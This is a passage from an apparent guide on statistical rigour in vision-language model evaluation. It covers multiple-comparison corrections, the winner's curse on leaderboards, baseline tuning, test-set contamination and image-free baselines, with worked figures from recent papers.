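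A team can make all of these choices in good faith. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, points out that if the choice of metric, cutoff or subset depends on the data, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number reported.

Readers can rarely count these choices, but *Beyond the Sink Token* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) discloses many of its own. Its decoding method, SHRINK, changes how a model divides its attention among the image, the question and the rest of the prompt. The paper tests SHRINK with five models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 45 comparisons. The main results table covers four of the models. Results for the fifth, InternVL3-8B, are in an appendix and show an average change of −0.03 points.

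Zhu and colleagues also tested SHRINK with two ways of answering. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B reasoned first, with randomly sampled tokens, SHRINK raised its average score from 49.9 to 55.0. They attribute much of this gain to more responses reaching a readable conclusion. When the same model answered directly with greedy decoding, it scored about 76 without SHRINK, and SHRINK changed that by −0.23 or +0.02 points, depending on how the images were prepared. If the paper had reported only the sampled results, readers would have seen a five-point gain with little sign that it disappears under direct answering.

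### Fourteen tests of a method that does nothing

The more tests a team runs, the more likely it is that some will look successful by chance. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. If a method has no effect and a team tests it on 14 benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, assuming the tests are independent. Half of the false positives will be losses, which a team is less likely to advertise, but the chance of at least one significant gain is still 30%.

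Counting wins is not much safer. A method that is equally likely to land above or below the baseline on each benchmark will win on 10 or more of the 14 about 9% of the time, and on 11 or more about 3% of the time. "Best on 10 of 14 benchmarks" is therefore weak evidence unless some of the margins are convincing on their own.

Reporting the highest of several scores inflates the result by an amount that depends on the number of candidates and how much their scores vary. If the versions are equally good, the standard deviation of their scores is again √(d / 2N), where d is the disagreement rate. The table shows how far the best score exceeds the average when d is 10%.

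| Versions tried | Average excess, in standard deviations | POPE, one split (points) | MM-Vet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, so most of it comes from the first ten. It is also smaller when the versions are similar. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run may disagree on only 2.5% of items, which would halve the figures. For LLaVA-1.5 on V\*'s spatial items, where variance between runs is large, the best of five seeds would exceed the average by about 4.9 points.

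Reporting the best of many results also makes a false positive more likely in a significance test. A version picked in advance has a 2.5% chance of beating an equally good baseline by a statistically significant margin, while the best of ten versions has about a 14% chance.

### The winner's curse on leaderboards

If the versions differ in quality, the one with the best score is probably better than average, and part of its lead is real. But a result picked for being the highest tends to overstate the true value, an effect called the winner's curse. This happens even when nobody is dishonest or tunes anything, because reading the top line of a leaderboard already selects the highest score.

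In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate the overstatement. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, they use a version of the bootstrap that draws only 268. They rank all the models on that draw and record how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. After 5,000 draws, they average these excesses and multiply the average by √(268/500), because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268. They then subtract this estimate from the leader's score.

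Each draw has fewer tasks than the benchmark to reduce the influence of chance differences in the original scores. Two equally good models will usually score slightly differently on the full benchmark, and an ordinary bootstrap would treat that accidental gap as real. With fewer tasks per draw, the noise is larger relative to the gap, so the simulated comparison is closer to the one that produced the original ranking, in which neither model had a real advantage.

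Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 benchmarks, covering software repair, customer-service agents, instruction following and the quality of written answers. It lowered the top score on each by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven of them. The two largest reductions, 3.86 and 3.07 points, were on benchmarks with 50 tasks each. By their approximation, halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

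Two of the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues grouped 13 systems into a leading tier whose order cannot be determined from the 500 tasks.

The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of inflation. This is a reason to doubt those seven records, but it doesn't disprove them, for two reasons. The estimate comes from a later snapshot with all 173 systems, and each previous record was probably inflated too, since it was also the highest score of its time.

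To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the gap between the winner's two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The method therefore works well on average, though it can overcorrect when real differences are about as large as the noise. It also covers only the models on the leaderboard, so if a team tried 60 versions and submitted one, the correction cannot account for the other 59.

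In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test several model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the rating by about 100 points, enough to win roughly 64% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. Singh and colleagues want the organisers to publish every submitted score permanently and cap the number of private variants.

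The winner's curse can also work against a new method. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026), Chen and Li consider a team that picks the best of several models on a set of items, trains it further, and compares the old and new versions on the same items. Luck inflates the old version's score, so the comparison tends to understate the gain. Chen and Li prove that a one-sided exact McNemar test still keeps the false-positive rate below 5% if the team fixed the recipe for the further training without looking at those items. A gain is therefore more credible when the baseline was picked for its high score, and less credible when the new model was.

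### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A correction for multiple comparisons makes each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. Suppose a method shows gains on six benchmarks, with the following p-values, sorted from smallest to largest. Five are below 0.05.

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
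| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.640 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

*Bonferroni* divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.0083, to every p-value. Only A passes.

*Holm* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. A passes, B passes with 0.009 against a limit of 0.010, and C fails. Every result after C also fails, even if its p-value is below its own limit.

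*Benjamini–Hochberg* compares the p-value in position k with a limit of k × 0.05/6, starting from the largest p-value. F and E exceed their limits, but D passes, with 0.030 against 0.0333. The procedure then counts D and the three gains with smaller p-values as significant, even though C exceeds its own limit.

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the share of false positives among the accepted results, averaged over many such analyses. It suits a long exploratory table, where one false entry among twenty does little harm, but is less suitable when a paper's whole claim depends on one starred number.

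Of the 45 comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, 26 had p-values below 0.05. If SHRINK had no effect in any of them, chance would produce two or three. After Holm correction, 18 remained significant, and after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 23 did. Two of the 18 are losses, both for InternVL3-8B. A gain of 2.6 points for LLaVA-OneVision on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, was not significant after either correction, while a gain of 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on POPE was significant after both. The smaller gain has stronger support because POPE has many more questions.

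### When the tests are correlated

The 51% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If both checkpoints are fixed, benchmarks with different images and questions are nearly independent, because the chance selection of POPE questions doesn't affect the selection of MMMU questions. But POPE's three splits share images and half of their questions, and when several methods are compared with one baseline, chance error in the baseline's score affects every comparison. If the claim is about a training method, the results on all the benchmarks also depend on whatever was unusual about that one training run.

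Suppose the 14 benchmarks form seven pairs, and both members of a pair always give the same result. The chance of at least one false positive falls from 51% to 30%, but the chance of winning on 10 or more benchmarks rises from 9% to 23%, because winning five pairs is now enough. Correlation makes it less likely that any false positive occurs but more likely that several occur together, so a run of wins on related benchmarks is weaker evidence than the same number of wins on independent ones.

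*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Four models form six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. The simulated rate was lower, at 19%, because pairs that share a model give correlated results. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4%, slightly below the intended 5%.

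On real data, Mandujano Reyes compared six models of similar size on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three still did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under another defensible analysis, one of those three missed the significance threshold (p = 0.0034 against 0.0033), which is too close to settle which model is better.

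Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any correlation between the tests, though they are stricter than necessary when the correlation is strong. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee requires independence or a form of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant covers every kind of dependence, but its p-value limits are much lower, and none of the six p-values in the example would meet them.

### Correction on two public benchmarks

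Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, applied these procedures to all 8,911 pairs of the 134 submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, whose ranking implies that one system in each pair is better. Abuah also tested whether prompting a model to reason step by step improved its answers on 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. The table shows how many comparisons each procedure accepted.

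| Procedure | SWE-bench, tasks treated as independent | SWE-bench, repositories treated as independent | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7,835 | 6,987 | 21 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 7,808 | 6,813 | 19 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 7,361 | 2,038 | 15 |
| Holm | 6,616 | 0 | 15 |
| Bonferroni | 6,467 | 0 | 15 |

The SWE-bench tasks come from only 12 code repositories, and tasks from one repository may favour the same system, so Abuah's stricter test treats each repository as one piece of evidence. With 12 repositories, the smallest p-value the test can produce is about 0.0005, but a Bonferroni correction for 8,911 tests requires one below 0.000006. No difference could pass, however large, so the zeros are not evidence that the systems are equally good.

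Ignoring the repositories is worse, because even the strictest correction can then fail. Abuah simulated leaderboards of six equally good systems with tasks in 12 clusters. When the test treated tasks as independent, 66% of the leaderboards still had at least one false positive after Bonferroni correction. Treating clusters as the units reduced this to 1.6%. A team using POPE should therefore first calculate p-values that account for several questions being about the same image, then correct for the number of tests.

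### Results that never reached the table

A correction accounts only for the tests that the team includes in it. If a team runs 60 independent tests of useless variants, reports the six smallest p-values and applies Bonferroni as if it had run only six tests, its threshold is 0.0083 when it should be 0.00083, and the chance that at least one result passes is about 40%. Such a correction can make a selected result more persuasive without making it more reliable. Abuah's software tracks which data an analysis has read, but it can't detect a test that someone ran elsewhere and left out.

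A held-out set solves much of this problem. The team picks its hyperparameters and checkpoint on one set of items, then scores the chosen model once on another. Luck on the selection items does not carry over to the new ones, so the second score does not overstate the model's accuracy, however many versions the team tried. Zhu and colleagues chose SHRINK's strength this way, using separate validation and test items for each benchmark.

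BLINK and MMMU have separate validation and test parts. POPE and MM-Vet do not, but a team could choose its model using half of POPE's images and report the score on the other half. The standard error would be 1.4 times as large, which is reasonable after a long search. The split protects less against an inflated score each time the team looks at the test score, changes the method and tries again, because the test score then influences which method the team chooses.

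Fixing the primary outcome in advance prevents a team from choosing the benchmark and metric that give the best result. If the team commits to accuracy on one test set, there is only one test, and the usual 5% level applies. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a primary metric tied to the main claim and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they are flattering. A team can also commit to a small group of tests. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which presents a model for time-series data, designates ten comparisons as primary, applies the Holm correction to them, and reports all others as secondary. All ten remain significant by a wide margin. Such a commitment is most convincing when outsiders can verify its date, which is the purpose of preregistration.

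### Tuning the new method harder than its baseline

Teams usually spend weeks on their own method and run the baseline with its default settings. Part of the resulting gain is luck from picking the best of many scores. If a team reports the best of 20 settings for its method and tries only one for the baseline, this selection gives the new method an advantage of 1.87 standard deviations on average. If the team tries 20 settings for each and both sets of scores have the same spread, the advantages cancel.

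The rest of the gain from tuning can be real. A well-chosen learning rate produces a better model, and the improvement will show up on new items too. A held-out set therefore removes the part of the gain that is due to luck, but it doesn't make the comparison with an untuned baseline fair. The baseline might have improved just as much with the same tuning, in which case the remaining gain comes from the tuning and not from the paper's method.

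A method that beats a plain model can still lose to a strong, tuned rival. Zhu and colleagues also built their idea into GIFT, an existing method for reducing hallucination. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the modified version averaged 80.1% on three yes-or-no hallucination tests, 4.5 points above the plain model. The original GIFT, after similar tuning on validation items, averaged 81.3%. A table without the tuned original would have shown a large gain, even though the change lowered GIFT's average by 1.2 points. On the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the modified version scored 0.75 points higher than the original.

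In the same paper, choosing SHRINK's strength separately for every benchmark gave LLaVA-OneVision an average gain of 5.1 points in the sampled setting. One strength for all benchmarks did equally well. Using the same strength for all five models reduced the gain to 3.9 points, so most of the gain did not depend on the search. Readers can judge this only if a paper reports results for a fixed setting as well as the best one.

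Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials is a fair starting point, but it doesn't always treat them equally. A method with five new hyperparameters may need more trials than a baseline with one, and the baseline may already have been tuned for its original paper. Plotting each method's best validation score against the number of trials would show whether the gap persists as the baseline gets more tuning.

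### Averages over many benchmarks

Averaging replaces 14 tests with one, if the team fixed the list of benchmarks in advance. It can also reveal a gain too small to detect on any single benchmark. With SHRINK, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained an average of 0.53 points over nine benchmarks, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.87, and this result remained significant after correction for the five models tested. The model's score rose on six of the nine benchmarks and fell on three, and only one of the gains remained significant after Holm's correction for all 45 comparisons. That gain, 2.4 points on VG-QA, a set of spatial questions, accounts for half of the average, so the result is little evidence of a broad improvement.

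An equal-weight average gives short benchmarks as much influence as long ones. Across one POPE split, GQA, MMMU's validation set, MM-Vet and V\*Bench, with 10% disagreement on each, the average gain has a standard error of 0.67 points, and MM-Vet and V\*Bench produce 87% of the variance of that gain. Ten extra correct answers on V\*Bench raise the five-benchmark average by about one point. Dropping the two short tests would reduce the smallest significant average gain from 1.3 to 0.8 points, but the average would cover fewer skills.

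Related benchmarks also get more combined weight in a ranking when there are more of them. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They then listed some benchmarks several times, which adds no information about any model. When every listing had equal weight, the repetition moved a model by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. When they gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average fell to 0.63 places.

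The new weights made the ranking more stable, but made almost no difference to how well it predicted results on benchmarks left out of the calculation. When models reported different benchmarks, the weights could make the ranking less stable, until Lin and Lin calculated them separately for each model. A vision-language paper that lists POPE's three splits as three benchmarks has the same problem on a smaller scale.

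### Does strict correction throw away real gains?

Strict correction for multiple tests makes true gains harder to detect, so a field that advances by small steps could discard many of them. On one POPE split with 10% disagreement, an ordinary test detects a true gain of 1.6 points 80% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, it detects the same gain about 45% of the time. Restoring the original power would take 1.8 times as many questions for 14 tests and 2.1 times as many for 40. Even before such a correction, Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that 11 of 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard fell short of the margin that a test with 80% power requires.

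The choice of family can also seem arbitrary. In the six-benchmark example, the gain on benchmark B is significant under Holm's correction. If the team adds five benchmarks that show no gain, the limit for B drops from 0.010 to 0.005, and the same gain is no longer significant. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (Ismail Fawaz, 2024) raises this objection to tables that compare many methods. Replacing one method with another made a previously non-significant difference between two other methods significant, although their results had not changed. Authors could exploit this by choosing which methods to include.

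These are good arguments against applying Bonferroni to everything, but they don't justify ignoring the number of tests. The family of tests that are corrected together should depend on what the paper claims. A paper needs no correction if it claims an improvement on one benchmark named in advance. It also needs none if it claims an improvement on every benchmark and requires each one to be significant, because a single failure would defeat the claim. Correction matters when a paper tests 14 benchmarks and bases its claim on whichever came out well.

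Arawjo warns that the Bonferroni correction is too conservative when comparisons share items. Teams can recover some of the lost power by resampling the items for all comparisons together and recording the largest chance difference each time. The resulting limit accounts for the actual correlation between comparisons.

A gain that fails the correction may still be real. The estimate and its interval are still the best information about the gain's size, so the paper should report them, but it should not present the gain as established. Researchers who believe in the gain can name it as the primary outcome of a new experiment on fresh items, where it has to pass only one test, at the ordinary 5% level.

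## Could the gain come from leaked test items or from questions that need no image?

Leaked test items and questions that need no image can both produce gains of several points that would persist across repeated runs and longer tests. Leaked items bias a comparison mainly when the new method's training data contain more of the test than the baseline's do. Questions that need no image are harder to deal with, because training can raise a model's score on them without teaching it anything about images.

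### What can leak

A benchmark is contaminated for a given model if test images, questions or answers were in that model's training data. In text-only contamination, the language model was trained on the question, perhaps with its answer, before it was connected to an image encoder. In image-only contamination, the model was trained on the test image, usually with a caption or other questions. In the most complete form, it was trained on the image and question together, often with the answer. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* that these leaks can enter at different stages, so a model can be contaminated even if its image data contain no test items.

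Training on a benchmark's images and their captions can leak answers even if the model has never seen the questions. POPE's photographs come from COCO, so a training caption that mentions a chair gives the answer to POPE's question about whether the photograph contains one.

### When does a leak bias a comparison?

A leak raises a score by the share of leaked items times the rise in accuracy on them. For a gain, only the difference between the two models matters:

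bias in the gain = inflation of the new model's score − inflation of the baseline's score

Suppose the new method's extra training data include 5% of the test items. Without them, the model would have got 60% of these items right. Now it gets them all right, so its score rises by 2 points. On a POPE split of 3,000 questions, that is 60 more correct answers. The gain would be highly significant under McNemar's test, which treats remembered answers the same as ones the model worked out.

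If both models start from the same contaminated checkpoint and then train on the same data, most of the inflation cancels when their scores are compared. The leak can also hide part of a real improvement. If both models answer 20% of the items from memory, a true gain of 3 points on the other items shows up as 2.4. The inflation cancels less well if one model trains on the leaked items more often. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, measure exposure as the number of copies of an item times the number of passes through the data. By that measure, a new model trained for three passes would have three times the exposure of a baseline trained for one.

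To measure the effect of leaked items, Song and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions mixed into its instruction data, and its score rose from 61.4% to about 70%. When they instead added 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set, the test score rose to 64.3%. Many developers would consider the second run legitimate, since no test question leaked. But if a paper added those questions to the training data for its new method and not for its baseline, it could report a 2.9-point gain that the method did not cause.

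Overlap does not always raise the score. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA, 765 questions about everyday photographs, into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples and trained for one pass. On the 440 questions they used for testing, the score fell from 52.1% to 51.8%. The ScienceQA result may be larger because familiarity with the subject matter helps on that test. When Song and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the models trained on leaked data still scored 5.9 points above the clean one, so they had learned more than the position of the right answer.

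### How much of the benchmarks is in public training data?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, compared images from three benchmarks (SEED-Bench, MMBench and MME) with those in three public training collections, the largest of which had 100 million images. They counted a test image as contaminated if its CLIPScore with a training image, here the similarity between the CLIP encoder's vectors for the two images, exceeded 0.9. They then used GPT-4 to judge whether each matching training image's caption gave away the answer to the test question. In the worst cases, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a match, and for 33.13% the caption also gave away the answer.

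These figures are the highest for any pairing of benchmark and collection, not averages. The 0.9 threshold came from pilot experiments, and two different photographs of similar scenes may pass it. The second figure means that a caption contained the answer to a third of the questions, not that those questions were in the training data. But commercial models train on far more than 100 million images, so the search could have missed many matches.

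The figures are less alarming when judging a gain, because any model trained on these collections, including the baseline, has the same overlap. The data a paper adds for its new method matter more and are usually small enough for the team to search. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, for example, fine-tuned on questions in POPE's format, so a reader would want to know how much those questions and their images overlap with POPE's.

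### Shuffling options and masking captions

Developers often keep their training data secret, so several teams have tried to detect leaks from a model's answers. Song and colleagues use two methods. For multiple-choice questions, they score the model on the original test and again after shuffling the options so that the right answer always changes position. A model that has memorised the original order should do worse on the shuffled version.

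One way to test for leaked captions is to reword each caption by translating it into Chinese and back, then remove a keyword from both versions. The model sees the image with each version and has to fill the gap. If it succeeds with the original caption but fails with the reworded one, it has probably seen the original before.

Both methods responded to the deliberate leaks. The clean model's ScienceQA score hardly changed after shuffling, while the contaminated models lost 2.1 to 3.4 points. But this leak covered the whole test and had inflated the score by nine points. Even without a deliberate leak, shuffling changes whether LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly on about 22% of ScienceQA questions, which gives the change in score a standard error of 1.3 points on 1,340 questions. A drop of 2.1 points could therefore be due to chance, and a leak worth only two or three points would almost certainly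 go undetected.

Song and colleagues apply the test to released models, and the same calculation separates their strong results from their weak ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.3 points (4.7 standard errors) on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions and 2.4 points (1.9 standard errors, just short of significance) on the test questions. Song and colleagues also label a 0.2-point drop for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny as minor leakage, though its standard error is 0.9 points. Even a significant drop shows only that the model is sensitive to the order of the options, which could result from a general preference for some positions as well as from leakage.

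They also measure the share of questions that a model got right before the options were shuffled and wrong afterward, and treat a high share as a sign that individual items leaked. This measure mostly picks out weak models. Fuyu-8B, which scores 37% on the ScienceQA test, has a share of 14.9%, while InternVL2-8B, which scores 92%, has 1.7%. A model that guesses will often switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the options are shuffled, whether or not it has seen the question.

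Song and colleagues acknowledge that a contaminated model may pass if its developer shuffled the options during training, or if it generalises well enough to answer the altered questions.

### Redrawing the image

Park and colleagues change the picture so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that has memorised the old answer should then fail, while one that looks at the picture should not. Their procedure has five steps:

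1. Pick one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer. For a photograph of a speed-limit sign, this might change the answer from 35 to 45.
2. Give GPT-4o the image, the question and both answers, and have it describe a version of the scene in which the new answer is right.
3. Have an image generator draw that scene, guided by the outlines of the original so that the composition stays the same.
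4. Discard every image for which the new answer is not clearly correct.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the original and redrawn items, and flag it if the redrawn score is lower.

The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model and test | Original items | Redrawn items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, one pass over the test | 41.8 | 33.3 | −8.5 |
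| Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar, three passes over the test | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B on RealWorldQA, clean | 52.1 | 56.4 | +4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B on RealWorldQA, test mixed into instruction data | 51.8 | 50.0 | −1.8 |

On MMStar, the method flagged all 12 contaminated models and neither of the clean ones. Older methods did worse on the same models. Circular evaluation, which rotates the answer options, missed three of the 12. Another method replaces the wrong options with irrelevant ones, which should help a clean model more than a contaminated one. It missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5.

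The false-alarm rate is much less certain. Park and colleagues tested three models that they treat as clean and four more, including GPT-4o, that they only assume to be clean. None raised an alarm, but a sample of seven is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 35%.

The method is also least convincing for the most realistic leak, shown in the table's last row. The score dropped by 1.8 points on 440 items, which is eight answers. If Wang's rule of thumb applies to two versions of a question, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the drop does not differ significantly from zero. In this case, at least, the leak had not inflated the score, so missing it would have done no harm.

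Park and colleagues found that 8 of the 440 redrawn RealWorldQA images and 17 of the 495 redrawn MMStar images differed too much from the originals, which allows a contaminated model to get both versions right. The method also requires questions that depend on the image, because a new picture cannot make another option correct if the text alone settles the answer.

A team could check a claimed gain by scoring both models on the redrawn items and seeing whether the new one keeps its lead. This would distinguish a real improvement from a large leak, but not from a small one. If the two models disagreed on 10% of 440 items, the lead would have to shrink by about 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

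### Fresh and withheld tests

No model can have memorised new questions, so using them removes the need to detect leaks. With the redrawing method, captioning 1,000 images costs less than $1.50, automatic filtering costs less than $2, and drawing the images takes four to six hours on one graphics processor. The greater drawback is the loss of items, since filtering left 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 and about a third of MMStar's 1,500. At 10% disagreement, this loss raises the smallest significant gain on MMStar from 1.6 to 2.8 points.

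The items in a fresh test may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score does not by itself show contamination. Yang and colleagues generate new versions of existing tests by adding or removing objects, widening the picture and rewording the question. Every model they tested lost accuracy, but they designed most of these changes to make the questions harder, so the losses do not measure memorisation.

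A model's scores on two versions of a test can also differ by chance. For *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that draws labelled points on a grid and used it to produce two versions of a test, each with 600 pairs of images. Neither version could have leaked, but an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.8% on one and 72.8% on the other. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

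Organisers can also withhold the answers or the whole test. NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, does not publish its test answers, so Song and colleagues had to use its validation set. But without the answers to each item, outsiders cannot run a paired comparison or find wrong labels, and someone has to score every submission.

Withholding a test also doesn't protect against clues that its questions share with public ones. ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with a private test set. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA's 573,000 public training questions, without the images. On the private test, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points. The small model had the advantage of training on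 questions of exactly this kind, so we can infer little about the other models from its rank. But it had no access to the X-rays and can't have trained on the private questions, so patterns in the wording must have been enough to produce its score.

### Scores without the image

The blind baseline is the score a model gets when someone removes the image or replaces it with a blank one. Dividing it by the normal score seems to give the share of performance that doesn't need the image, but this ratio also counts lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues correct for them:

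blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Chance is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% with four options and zero when the model must write its own answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions. The first three columns of numbers are percentages.

| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
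| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Without the image, the model keeps about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse and about a quarter on BLINK. The BLINK figure is imprecise (interval 0.09 to 0.45) because the model is only 11.6 points above chance even with the image. The raw ratio, which doesn't correct for chance, makes the two benchmarks seem equally easy to answer without the image.

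On yes-or-no tests, the choice of chance level can decide the result. For HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucination, the ratio is 0.79 if chance is set at zero and −0.26 if it is set at 50%. For POPE, 50% accuracy is a sensible chance level. The raw ratio is especially misleading with F1, because always answering yes scores 66.7, which is already 78% of an F1 of 86.

The correction also weakens one piece of evidence for leaks in language models. Song and colleagues gave MMStar questions without images to the language models inside several vision-language models, and told them to say when they did not know. Llama 2 still answered 25.6% correctly. Song and colleagues interpret this as contamination, but random guessing gives about 26.9% on MMStar, so Llama 2 may have ignored the instruction and guessed.

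### Models that describe images they never received

Asadi and colleagues tested leading models of late 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 200 questions that refer to an image without supplying one. On average, each model confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, a behavior Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. With the extra instructions typical of benchmark runs, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

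They then ran four models on six image and video benchmarks without the images and without telling the models that these were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, though guessing accounts for part of this. For example, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% of MMMU-Pro's four-option questions right without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing from both scores lowers that to 45%.

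The paper also reports that, in every case, the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added. This is almost bound to happen on VQA-RAD, because the paper used only yes-or-no questions from it. Guessing gives about 50%, so images can add at most about 50 points. The corrected figure for MMMU-Pro is still high for a benchmark whose makers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

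A model's score without images depends on how it is prompted. Benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, then remove the questions it gets right. But GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when given the same questions without the image and with no comment. It scored lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2, a split that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries. The model may pick up subtler clues when it behaves as if it had an image, or it may become more cautious when told to guess. In either case, the usual filter leaves in some questions that need no image.

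As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without seeing the image. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, though much of that could be due to lucky guesses. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* gives the chance that at least one of M random guessers gets an N-option question right as 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M. For three guessers and four options this is 58%, so a benchmark could lose more than half its questions even if every one required its image.

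The filtered scores are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This is probably because the filter removes questions where a model's first guess is right and keeps those where it is wrong. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from leading Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points to trailing it by 1.1, but only 428 questions remained, so the 1.1-point gap is five answers. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

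A correct blind answer does not prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that blind answers come from either clues in the text or an image that the model in effect imagines. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two models to separate cases where the answer stayed the same without the image from cases where the model said it needed one. On matched pairs of reworded questions from VQA-RAD, the classifiers were correct about 96% of the time, so the two kinds of response look different inside the model. But an answer can also stay the same because the image confirmed a good guess.

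### Training with gray canvases

The blind baseline shows whether a model needs the image at test time, but not whether it learned anything from images during training. Researchers claim that it did when they credit a gain to better visual skills. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing the images during training.

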